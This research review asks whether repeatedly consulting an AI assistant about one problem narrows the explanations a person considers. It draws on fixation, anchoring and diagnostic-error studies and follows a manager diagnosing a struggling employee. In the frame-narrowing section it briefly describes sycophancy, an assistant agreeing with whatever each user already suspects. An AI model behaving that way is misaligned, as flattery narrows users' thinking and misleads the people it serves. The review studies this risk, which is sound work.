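# Measuring whether repeated use of an AI assistant narrows the explanations a person considers

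## What is frame narrowing, and when is it a problem?

People often consult an AI assistant like ChatGPT repeatedly about the same problem, such as a strained friendship or a colleague's puzzling behaviour, and each time it offers an interpretation. After many such conversations, a person may consider fewer explanations of the problem than the evidence justifies. This report uses "frame narrowing" as a working name for that effect. Psychology has no standard construct of that name, and most of the relevant research measured something related, such as the variety of people's ideas or their trust in a system.

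The closest existing account is a conjecture by Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. They note that people's existing beliefs shape what they ask. The assistant then adapts its replies to the user and tends to agree, while the user leaves some of the searching and comparing to the assistant. Over repeated conversations, they suggest, people keep exploring some alternatives and lose sight of others, ask narrower questions, and grow more confident without new information. They call this gradual change cognitive drift. It also includes shifts in belief and in what a person accepts as adequate evidence, so it is much broader than frame narrowing. The paper gives theoretical reasons to expect an effect, but it has no data of its own and doesn't estimate the effect's size.

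### Hypotheses, frames and breadth

Suppose a manager notices in January that a team member's work is slipping. Every Monday she describes the past week to an AI assistant and asks why. Five explanations are plausible at the start. He may have lost interest in the job (disengagement), have too much to do (overload), be ill, be in conflict with a colleague, or not know what she expects of him (unclear goals). Each time, the assistant interprets the events as signs of disengagement.

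Each of the five is a hypothesis, a candidate explanation of a situation. The manager's hypothesis set consists of the hypotheses she is considering about this question at one time. The set is broader when it holds more distinct hypotheses and when she spreads her belief over them more evenly. "He is bored" and "he has lost his motivation" count as one hypothesis because they are two wordings of the same explanation. If she can name all five but puts nearly all her belief on disengagement, her set is narrower than that of someone who takes the five about equally seriously.

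A frame is a way of seeing a situation that determines which hypotheses come to mind and what counts as evidence. The idea comes from research on sensemaking, the study of how people work out what is happening around them. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) proposed in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, that people simultaneously fit data into a frame and fit a frame around the data. The frame determines which facts a person notices as relevant and how they interpret them.

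One of their test cases, based on real events in Kosovo, shows the difference between a frame and a hypothesis. US forces were escorting a bus that carried Serb students to college. After the forces withdrew the armoured escort in stages and put a lightly armed guard on board instead, ridership fell from between 60 and 80 students a day to 10. Someone who assumes that the students decide whether to ride can still produce several hypotheses, such as fear, cost or an inconvenient route. But the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, and only three participants in the experiment thought of the family. Half of the most expert participants asked who was making the decision, against 5% of laypeople and 9% of trained novices. The frame was the assumption that the students choose, which nobody listed as an explanation but which determined the explanations that could be listed.

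The manager's case has the same structure. If she sees the problem as one of attitude, she readily thinks of disengagement, takes a curt email as evidence of it, and hardly notices the two extra projects he took on in December. If she sees it as a problem of how the team organises its work, she thinks first of overload and unclear goals, and the same email may mean only that he was in a hurry. Frames can change, though. The abstract of *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, on the same theory, describes how frames define what counts as data and how new data, in turn, change the frame.

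The phrase "frame narrowing" therefore refers to a suspected cause, while the quantity to measure is breadth. Connecting the two requires assuming that a person who holds on to one frame will come up with fewer hypotheses. This is reasonable, and Sieck and colleagues describe something close to it as "fixation errors", in which people give less consideration to alternative frames or keep one that they should drop. But a person can draw many hypotheses from one rich frame, or switch to a new frame and come up with only one, so a count of hypotheses is an imperfect guide to whether the person has changed frames.

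### Four changes that look alike

In March the manager tells a friend that the problem is disengagement, which she would not have said in January. Four different changes could explain the remark, and each can occur without the other three, so the friend may be wrong to conclude that her thinking has narrowed.

She may have changed her mind. In January she thought unclear goals were the most likely explanation and disengagement the second most likely. By March she had reversed that order. She still takes all five hypotheses seriously and spreads her belief across them as evenly as before, so her breadth has not changed.

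She may have grown more confident. Breadth includes evenness, so if she moves belief from the other four hypotheses to disengagement, her breadth falls as her confidence in disengagement rises. But confidence can also mean how sure she feels that her whole assessment is sound, and that feeling can grow until she is ready to act on the assessment, even if the odds she would give each hypothesis don't change. Her confidence in the leading hypothesis can also rise without her breadth falling. If she had begun with only disengagement and overload in mind, at even odds, and ended with disengagement at 60% and the rest spread over the other four, she would be more confident in disengagement and would be considering more hypotheses.

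She may be considering fewer hypotheses. Illness and conflict no longer come to mind. Disengagement is still her favourite explanation at 40%, the same as in January, because the probability she gave to illness and conflict has moved to overload and unclear goals. The friend would see no change if they asked only for her best guess and how sure she was of it.

The manager's explanations may instead have become more like other people's. Suppose that managers across the firm put similar questions to the same assistant. In January each of them considered five explanations, but the lists differed. One had thought of a sick parent, another of bad software. By March they all consider the five that the assistant tends to mention, which happen to be the five she started with. This is homogenisation, in which different people's ideas become more alike. No one considers fewer explanations than before,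 and this manager's own thinking has not changed. An assistant could also narrow each person's explanations while making people differ more. If it mostly agrees with whatever each user already suspects (researchers call this tendency sycophancy), it could leave one manager considering only disengagement and another only overload.

Some evidence suggests that these differences occur in practice. In the experiments by Sieck and colleagues, more experienced personnel considered more hypotheses and were also more confident, so high confidence is a poor indicator that someone has considered few hypotheses. In the bus case, laypeople's average confidence rose from 70.0 to 74.1 after they talked through the scenario aloud, although hardly anyone had found the true cause. The finding about experience compares different people, so it cannot show how confidence and the number of hypotheses would change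 in one person over time.

There is better evidence that homogenisation can occur without a loss of breadth. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) measured both in the same 33 people. Participants had eight minutes per prompt to think of ideas, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun. They answered two prompts with a 2023 version of ChatGPT and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that carry cryptic advice for artists. The researchers used software to represent the meaning of each idea as a point in space, then measured its distance from the average of everybody's ideas and from the average of the participant's own. With ChatGPT, ideas lay closer to everybody's average (a mean distance of 0.24, against 0.28 with the cards) but about as far from the participant's own (0.65 against 0.66). Each participant's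 ideas also fell into about 27% more categories with ChatGPT than with the cards.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT does not make people fixate, meaning that it does not make other ideas harder for them to find. This is weak reassurance for the manager, because she is trying to diagnose a problem, while the participants were told to produce as many ideas as possible. They also worked for only about an hour and had the tool available throughout, so the study could not show what they would have thought of later on their own. Anderson and colleagues suggest that participants did not fixate because they could see the list of ideas they had written and keep adding to it until it looked varied enough. The manager has no such list and would have to remember in March what she had thought possible in January.

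Another experiment found less variety within each person's ideas. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants who received a list of strategies from a language model produced more similar ideas within each round than participants who received no response from the model. Their ideas remained more similar in a later test phase, when they worked without it. The two kinds of diversity can also move in opposite directions in language models themselves. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting a model to take on the personas of ordinary individuals made its separate sources of ideas more distinct but strengthened fixation, the influence of early ideas on later ones.

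Frame narrowing concerns a single person, so it could harm someone even if they were an assistant's only user. Homogenisation, in which different users' ideas become more alike, is a problem for a firm or a culture. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pool 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and find a small homogenisation effect across users, but this doesn't show whether any one user's range of ideas narrowed. Users are unlikely to notice homogenisation themselves. Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that people who work with AI tools tend to check whether an idea is new to them and seldom check whether it differs from what others would produce.

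### When considering fewer hypotheses is good reasoning

Careful thinking often reduces the number of hypotheses a person considers. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing quickly because their researchers followed a routine. They listed alternative hypotheses, ran an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, and then repeated the process with finer hypotheses about whatever remained. Each round is meant to leave fewer hypotheses under consideration.

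The manager can do the same on a small scale. She checks his task list and finds that his workload has not grown since the autumn. When she asks how he is, he tells her, credibly, that he is well and gets on with everyone. She now has good reason to drop overload, illness and conflict, and to consider two hypotheses instead of five. This is warranted narrowing, a fall in breadth that the evidence justifies. A researcher who recorded only the fall from five to two would mistake it for harm.

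The quantity of interest is therefore a gap between two falls, the one that occurred and the one that should have. Write *B*₀ for the manager's breadth in January, *B* for her breadth in March, and *B*\* for the breadth that her evidence would leave a careful reasoner with in March. The excess is

(*B*₀ − *B*) − (*B*₀ − *B*\*) = *B*\* − *B*.

If a person began with five hypotheses, the evidence justifies keeping three, and she now considers only one, the excess narrowing is two. This measure counts hypotheses and ignores how evenly she weighs them. Excess narrowing can also be negative. For example, an assistant that lists a dozen possibilities every week might keep her worrying about explanations she has good reason to discard. A value of zero shows only that she kept the right number of hypotheses, which may not be the right ones.

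It is equally important to compare the manager's breadth in March with what it would have been without the assistant, because people settle on favourite explanations without any help. If she would have been down to two hypotheses on her own, the assistant caused only one of the two excess losses. A result is worrying only if the narrowing goes beyond what the evidence justifies and the assistant caused it. Both are hard to establish, because nobody can observe the same manager over the same winter with and without the assistant, and working out what the evidence justifies in a messy human situation takes judgement.

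Repetition makes that judgement harder. The assistant's first reading is some evidence, as a well-informed adviser's opinion would be. Its tenth reading of much the same facts adds very little, because the same system has processed the same kind of description. If the manager treats ten similar answers as ten independent pieces of evidence, she will narrow her explanations more than she should. Anyone assessing her has to identify the weeks in which she learned new facts and didn't just receive another answer.

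A study that compared belief only with evidence received would miss some of the harm, because a frame also affects what evidence a person looks for. Once the manager is sure that the problem is the employee's attitude, she stops checking the task list, tells the assistant only about his sullen moments, and never learns that his workload doubled in February. The evidence that reached her may fully justify her narrowing. The geologist Chamberlin described this process in 1890 in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. A premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, then a "ruling theory", while its author unconsciously picks out the facts that fit and neglects the rest. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues recommend recording how people search, when they stop and what they verify, as well as what they believe.

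Chamberlin also argues for keeping several hypotheses even when one is clearly true, because several causes may act together. Rivers, glaciers and the sinking of the earth's crust had each been proposed as the origin of the Great Lake basins, and he thought all three had contributed. A person who finds one real cause is liable to stop looking for others. The team member may indeed be disengaged, but because nobody has told him what his job now is. A manager who has stopped considering unclear goals as an explanation would then be right about the disengagement but still choose the wrong remedy.

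The harm from frame narrowing depends on which hypothesis is lost. The manager loses little if she forgets to consider a minor quarrel, but if she forgets to consider illness, she may discipline someone who needs a doctor. It also matters why the hypothesis is missing. Illness is absent from her set both when it no longer occurs to her and when she has rejected it for a reason she can still give, but in the second case she knows what would make her reconsider.

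### Within a session, over weeks, and on new problems

During a session (one conversation with the assistant), breadth will often fall for ordinary reasons. After half an hour spent on disengagement, the manager has disengagement in mind, but by the following Monday she may again consider all five hypotheses. Her breadth could fall in every session and recover before the next, all winter, with no lasting change. Frame narrowing, as used here, requires the set of hypotheses she brings to each new session, before she types anything, to shrink over the weeks. To detect that, a researcher needs an unaided probe, a test of which hypotheses she considers without access to the assistant.

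Lopez-Lopez and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a user might notice during a conversation, such as a sudden feeling of certainty, and what appears only over days or weeks, such as a habit of rephrasing one question. They add that "drift is not inherently harmful", since repeated use can also support learning. Most of the evidence covers only the short term. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session and measure effects immediately, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. Longer studies have mainly tracked trust and reliance, which could stay constant while a person's unaided reasoning got better or worse.

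Narrowing on one problem might also become a habit that the manager carries to others. When a second team member misses a deadline in April, for example, she might think first of disengagement. Chamberlin noticed that people naturally apply their explanation of one event to similar events as they come up, until they have a general theory based on little more than their first hasty look. She could conceivably also start to consider fewer explanations of anything, including a budget overrun that has nothing to do with motivation. Chamberlin believed that years of working with several hypotheses at once train the mind to think along parallel lines. We can only guess whether years of receiving one interpretation at a time would have the opposite effect.

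Carrying an explanation over to a new case can also be justified. If the first team member had told her that he was bored and looking for another job, she would have learned something about what goes wrong in her team, and she could sensibly give disengagement a little more weight the next time. She has much less reason to start with disengagement if all she has from the winter is the assistant's repeated opinion.

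## Does seeing one answer make others harder to find?

Once the assistant has told the manager that her team member has lost interest in his job, she may find it harder to think of other explanations, such as illness or overload. Psychologists call this fixation, whether the first idea was the person's own or came from someone else. They have studied it since about 1930, mostly with puzzles and design tasks that take less than an hour. The experiments provide good evidence that a first answer can make others harder to think of during the task, but very little evidence about whether the effect lasts for days.

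### Water jars and chess

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments with a puzzle in which the solver must measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). Luchins's participants solved six problems that all needed this method, as Shulman (1951) recounts in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*. They then received two test problems that also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the long method works, but so does 23 − 3. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to these test problems used the long method.

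That figure may reflect a choice to save time as much as a failure to see the shorter method. Shulman pointed out that someone who has practised the long method can apply it in seconds, and might lose time by looking for a shorter one. Luchins's next problem was a better test, because only the short method solved it. Many participants said it could not be solved. People who had not done the earlier problems solved it quickly, according to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (*Einstellung* is German for a mental set).

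The same three psychologists found the effect in experts. They gave strong chess players a position with two routes to checkmate and asked for the shortest. One route took five moves and ended in a smothered mate, a pattern that all good players know. The other took three moves but was less familiar. Every player quickly saw the familiar mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found it, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the next two ranks down. The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, and everyone who had failed found the three-move solution, so they clearly had the skill to find it. With the familiar mate available, the players performed like players about three standard deviations weaker, a gap so large that the weaker player almost never wins.

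To find out why, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded where other expert players looked. The players believed they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces involved in the one they already had. The manager might likewise reread a month of emails, sincerely meaning to consider other explanations, and still dwell on the curt messages. Her report that she looked for alternatives would therefore be weak evidence that she did.

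People fixate less on a familiar solution when it plainly fails. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually shifted their attention elsewhere. This should worry the manager, because a wrong explanation of a colleague's behaviour rarely fails as visibly as a losing chess move. She could believe all winter that her colleague is disengaged without seeing anything she would count as disproving it.

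### Examples that designers copy

In the chess and water-jar experiments, people fixated on a solution they had worked out themselves, whereas the manager gets hers from an assistant. A closer comparison is a 1991 experiment by David Jansson and Steven Smith, described in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017). Student designers worked alone on problems such as designing a car-mounted bicycle rack or a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. Some also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, including features that contradicted the brief. These students tended to repeat the pictured features in their own designs, even when instructed to avoid particular ones.

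Students with and without the picture produced about the same number of designs, as Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) note in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. The groups differed in how closely their designs resembled the example, which a count would have missed. Similarly, the manager could write down five explanations in March that are all versions of disengagement.

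Many researchers have since repeated the experiment with variations. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but that those ideas were more novel. A single, uncommon example helped most. They suggest that an example leads people to search one region of the problem more deeply. This often suits a designer, who needs only one excellent cup, but it is less suited to making a diagnosis, because a detailed account of disengagement is no use if the real cause is illness.

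Some of the apparent copying may be coincidence. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of sixteen senior engineering students, asks whether it shows unconscious conformity or is "a product of sampling probability". Some solutions are so common that people would often reach them anyway, so a designer who draws a cup with a lid after seeing one may have copied nothing. A comparison group that sees no example addresses much of this problem by showing how often the same features appear anyway. Any test of the manager needs the same comparison, because disengagement is an obvious explanation that the manager might think of unprompted.

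People also fixate on their own ideas. In *Design fixation from initial examples*, half of the students saw an example and half sketched a first design of their own. Over the next 30 minutes, the students who had sketched their own design stayed closer to it than the others stayed to the example. One person's ideas tend to resemble each other, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Even so, the manager may fixate on her own first hunch at least as much as on anything the assistant tells her.

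### How one hypothesis can keep others out of mind

Research on memory suggests a mechanism. People asked to name the US states recall fewer if they are first given several of the names. Bilalić and colleagues cite this 1968 result as probably related to the chess effect. In the same year, the psychologist Norman Slamecka reported that people who had studied a list of words recalled fewer of the remaining words when he gave them some of the list as reminders. Psychologists call this part-list cueing. The supplied words seem to compete with the rest and hinder recall. Something similar may happen when people look for causes, since those who work from a supplied list tend to overlook causes it omits.

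In *Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation and Human Judgment* (2008), Rick Thomas and colleagues describe HyGene, a model of how people use memory in diagnosis. In this model, a person who notices something that needs explaining, such as a missed deadline, recalls similar cases. These memories bring hypotheses to mind one at a time, usually starting with those that explained such cases most often. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few hypotheses. A new one joins the set only if its activation in memory is strong enough to compete with those already there. After enough failed attempts to add one, the person stops searching. They then judge how probable each hypothesis is by comparing it with the others in the set, and they also use the set to decide what to check next.

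Now suppose the manager has just read that her team member is disengaged. That hypothesis is already in the set and strongly active, so illness needs more support to enter the set. Each time she recalls disengagement again, she uses up an attempt without adding a hypothesis, and she may give up sooner. With fewer alternatives to compare it with, disengagement will then seem more probable, although she has learned nothing new. Thomas and colleagues did not study AI assistants, so this is a prediction from the model, not a finding.

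The model also allows for the opposite result, because the assistant may mention an explanation the manager would never have thought of. Suppose she would have found four explanations alone. If the assistant's answer adds a fifth but blocks two of the four, she ends up with three. If it blocks none, she ends up with five. The net effect depends on how typical the assistant's answers are and how strongly they interfere with her own recall. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that language models concentrate on typical ideas, and that reading those ideas suppresses the ones a person could have produced unaided. The paper doesn't test this argument.

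### AI images and language models

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues were among the first to test whether an AI tool causes fixation. They ran their experiment in 2023 with version 4 of the image generator Midjourney, which is now several generations old. Sixty people with some design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars for a kind, caring chatbot as they could. All of them saw an example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty could use Midjourney for inspiration, twenty could use Google Images, and twenty had neither. The researchers measured fixation as the share of the robot's features that reappeared in each sketch.

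The Midjourney and Google Images groups both copied more of the robot than the group with no tool. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated increase was 0.32 with Midjourney and 0.27 with Google Images, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. People with Midjourney also produced fewer sketches of fewer types, but these decreases were too uncertain to rule out no effect, and the estimated decreases were larger with Google Images. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that looking at pictures increases fixation, but only weak evidence that AI pictures are worse than others.

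It is more useful for showing how a user's prompts and a tool's output can reinforce each other. Of the 117 prompts that participants typed, 44% contained words copied from the brief, and more than half contained "robot", "chatbot" or a similar word. Midjourney returned humanoid robots in 44% of its images. The more features of the example the latest images contained, the more the next sketch tended to contain (a correlation of 0.56). Similarly, a person who describes a problem in terms of one explanation can get that explanation back in more detail. If the manager asks why her team member has stopped caring, her question already assumes that not caring is the problem.

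Some participants moved away from the robot but then fixated on something else. One typed "goddess", got pictures of women's faces, and drew three similar faces in a row. The researchers call this fixation displacement. They give individual examples but didn't measure how common it was. Their score couldn't have detected it, because a woman's face shares few features with the robot and so counts as low fixation. A study of the manager could make the same mistake. If she began the winter convinced that the explanation was overload, and the assistant convinced her that it was disengagement instead, a researcher who tracked only her first hypothesis would record that she had become more open-minded.

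Conversations with a language model differ from image generation because a user can ask for alternatives or argue back. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people used an early version of ChatGPT to think of ways to protect an egg dropped from ten metres. The participants had more ideas but remained fixated on particular kinds of solution.

The point at which a person first consults the model may matter. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. The first group's ideas shared more wording with the model's, but some of that difference was built into the design, because the second group wrote at least three ideas before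 the model could influence them. The first group had only marginally fewer ideas, and the variety within each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence of narrowing, and the task took only about 20 minutes.

How the model takes part probably matters more. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) had 486 people propose new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas. When the model rewrote the ideas itself, quality rose but the ideas became less diverse. When it asked questions and left the thinking to the participant, quality also rose, and diversity stayed steady or increased. A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on product ideas, supported these findings. The researchers measured diversity across all participants' ideas, so the result concerns homogenisation and not the breadth of any one person's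 ideas.

Layout can also make a difference. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people examined more distinct ideas with a tool that displayed varied options on cards than with ChatGPT, where one participant found that the ideas were "kind of lost in the text". People may not keep in mind later every idea they examine on a screen. Still, these two studies suggest that giving someone a single finished answer is worst for variety, and an assistant that gives the manager one interpretation every Monday does this.

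### Repetition, recovery and delay

Luchins believed that one practice problem was enough to create a mental set and that further practice made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this with 81 students in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. Each student solved between 0 and 40 practice problems that needed the long method. The students then attempted two test problems that either method could solve, one that only the short method could solve, and two more that either could solve.

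| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both early test problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both later test problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

One practice problem was enough to make most students miss the short method or pass it over, but they still found it when they needed it and then kept using it. After 40 practice problems, fewer than half found it at all, and most went back to the long method afterwards. A single exposure produced most of the initial effect, and repetition made the fixation harder to overcome. Some theories predict that very heavy practice restores flexibility by freeing people to reflect, but Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of recovery within 40 problems.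 Each column covers only about 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough.

The manager's situation only partly resembles the students'. They carried out the long method themselves and it worked every time, whereas she reads an interpretation that nobody has confirmed. Her situation is closer to theirs if she builds on the interpretation each week, by explaining it to a friend or planning meetings around it. The students also did all 40 repetitions in one sitting, while hers are a week apart.

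Researchers know more about what reduces fixation than about how long it lasts. People fixate less when the old method fails, as the table and the chess blunders show. Having time to think also helps, since Luchins found that people under time pressure were more likely to keep using the long method. Telling Jansson and Smith's students to avoid certain features did not stop them from copying, but Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius reduced copying among 12 student teams by teaching them about fixation itself (*Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*). Fresh prompts may help too. The students who had fixated on an example or on their own first sketch did so less in a second half-hour, when they worked with a set of idea-generating prompts. Every student used the prompts, however, so the extra time alone could explain the improvement. The pooled design studies suggest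 choosing unusual examples, which for the manager might mean asking the assistant for an explanation she would not expect.

How long the effect lasts matters most for someone who consults an assistant weekly. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which breaks reduced fixation, though their own session was too short to include one. In the chess experiments, some of the effect remained after the familiar solution was removed. Players who had seen the familiar mate took 78 seconds to find the three-move mate once it was the only solution, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who started with that position. In the experiment with lists of strategies from a language model, an effect also persisted without the model, but, as Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel point out, participants had only read lists prepared by the researchers and had not conversed with the model.

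*Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots* (2025) reports a two-day study in which participants worked with either a structured chatbot or one that adapted to them. The researchers compared every idea with a transparent face mask, one of the examples supplied at the start. On the second day, ideas were more similar to the mask in the structured group and less similar in the adaptive group. This suggests that the chatbot's style can affect whether ideas move toward or away from an example overnight. The comparison doesn't show how many different ideas each person had. It also doesn't show what they would have thought of alone, because they still had the chatbot on the second day.

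If fixation fades within a few days, the manager will start each Monday with all five hypotheses, no matter how often the assistant has suggested disengagement. If each session leaves a small lasting effect, those effects could add up over the winter, as practice did with the water jars. These experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities because none of them followed people for weeks.

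## Does a first interpretation anchor later ones?

In March the manager may still be able to think of illness and overload, but judge everything by the explanation she heard first. Psychologists call the influence of an initial value or judgement on later ones "anchoring". It differs from fixation because a person may still have all the alternatives in mind but believe the first one more than she should. Most anchoring experiments use numbers, so applying their results to interpretations takes some guesswork. There is more direct evidence from medicine, where a few researchers have given doctors a suggested diagnosis and counted the alternatives they then listed.

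### Anchoring on numbers

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known experiment on anchoring. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose number was 10 and 45% among those whose number was 65.

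*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, when people only see it in passing, or when it measures something other than what they have to judge. An assistant's interpretation isn't random, so it may influence people more than a random number would. But it also carries some information, so part of that influence is justified.

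Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and move away until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that plausible anchors also sway estimates. In an earlier study of house prices, anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All of these prices were believable, so people had no reason to adjust.

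Another proposed mechanism for anchoring is selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is about that long and looks for knowledge that fits, such as how far the United States stretches from north to south. That knowledge then comes to mind more easily when they estimate the river's length. Someone who compares the river with 200 miles can answer by thinking only about the stretch in Louisiana.

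Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students. Some were asked, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. Later estimates of its height differed by 1.75 standard deviations between the high and low anchors, but estimates of its width differed by only 0.24. This suggests that the comparison brought to mind knowledge about height, which is of little use for judging width. A number that simply stuck in the mind should have affected both estimates equally. The effect sizes are rough because each condition had only eight students.

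Neither explanation has held up well. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) published *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the rival account in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If people stop adjusting too soon, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, they did not. In the study of river lengths, high anchors raised estimates by an average of 1,567 km compared with low ones, but a time limit made no significant difference. The test wasn't perfect, since participants with the limit worked about twice as fast but didn't report feeling more hurried. Anchoring on numbers is well established, but its explanation isn't settled, which makes it harder to predict what a verbal anchor would do.

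### From numbers to interpretations

Insufficient adjustment requires a scale, and no series of small steps leads from disengagement to illness. The account could still apply to the manager in two ways. If the assistant says that disengagement is 80% likely, she might lower the figure only to 65% when the evidence supports 40%. Or she might amend the assistant's interpretation until it seems acceptable, for example from "he is disengaged" to "he has been disengaged since the reorganisation", and never reach a rival explanation.

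Selective accessibility applies more easily to interpretations, because the anchor in that account is already a hypothesis to test. The manager asks herself whether her team member is disengaged and recalls his curt emails and a meeting he skipped. The following week, these come to mind first. Her breadth could then fall while she still holds all five hypotheses, because the evidence she remembers increasingly favours one of them. The Brandenburg Gate result suggests that the effect is weaker when the judgement concerns a different attribute, so memories of his moods should sway her view of his motivation more than her view of his workload.

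*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* comes close to testing whether an anchor changes which ideas occur to people. Participants compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If anchors bring matching knowledge to mind, the examples should have had values near the anchor, but they showed no such bias. The examples did tend to agree with participants' own later estimates, so they were related to the judgement even though the anchor had not shaped them. This is evidence against the idea that a first interpretation filters later hypotheses, but it is modest, because an example with a certain size or weight is far simpler than an explanation of someone's behaviour.

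The manager's reaction to the interpretation may also affect whether it anchors her. In *Anchoring Revisited*, Grau and Bohner ran two studies with 184 participants and found support for the view that people recall knowledge that fits their own answer to the comparison question, whatever the anchor was. By analogy, a manager who reads "disengaged" and thinks "no, that isn't like him" would recall reasons to doubt it, so the weekly interpretation would anchor her only if she accepted it.

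Very few experiments have used words as anchors. Röseler and colleagues mention one by Yik and colleagues (2019), in which participants inferred the feelings of characters in stories. The anchors had a stronger effect on participants under time pressure. Inferring feelings is closer to the manager's task than estimating the length of a river is, but the experiment measured a shift in one judgement, not the number of explanations people considered.

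### How long an anchor lasts

Anchors can still influence people's answers to general-knowledge questions a week later, unless people were mentally occupied with something else when they considered the anchor. Yoon and Fong (2019) report this in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, summarising Mussweiler's *The durability of anchoring effects* (2001) and later work by Blankenship and colleagues (2008). Thinking about an anchor thus seems to help it last, so an interpretation that a manager discusses at length with an assistant may last too.

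Yoon and Fong themselves followed people for longer, up to five months in a pilot study and up to eight weeks in their first main experiment. In the main experiment, 150 students each drew a random price between $0 and $99. They said whether they would buy each of six items, such as a keyboard or a restaurant dinner, at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some decisions led to real purchases, so participants had a reason to answer carefully. In the first session, each extra dollar in the drawn price raised the most they would pay by 24 cents. The effect fell sharply within a week, then held steady, and was still 14 cents after eight weeks. By then, most students could not recall the number they had drawn, and the experiment did not detect a larger effect among those who could.

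If interpretations behaved like prices, much of the first one's influence on the manager would fade by the following Monday, and the rest would last into spring. But these students saw the random price in only one session. Some of them stated their own prices again after a week, without seeing the random price, and this made no detectable difference. An assistant that suggests disengagement every Monday repeats the anchor, and the experiment can't show whether repetition would strengthen the lasting effect. It also recorded a single estimate per item, not the range of alternatives people considered.

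It would be difficult to measure how strongly a first interpretation anchors one particular person. Röseler, Weber and colleagues pooled more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that the usual scores do not reliably show who is easily anchored. A researcher therefore couldn't use the manager's score on a set of anchoring questions to predict how much the assistant would affect her.

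### Counting the alternatives that doctors consider

Doctors routinely write down their hypothesis set as a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Premature closure occurs when a doctor settles on an initial diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. It was the most common cognitive factor in a 2005 study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine by Graber and colleagues. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of diagnosis by language models, cites that study as one of its starting points.

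Premature closure is closer to frame narrowing than anchoring is, because it concerns which alternatives a doctor considers. But Graber and colleagues looked back at cases that had gone wrong. That sample leaves out doctors who stopped early and were right, so it can't show how often early stopping does harm. It also can't show whether someone else's suggestion makes doctors stop, which would take an experiment to test.

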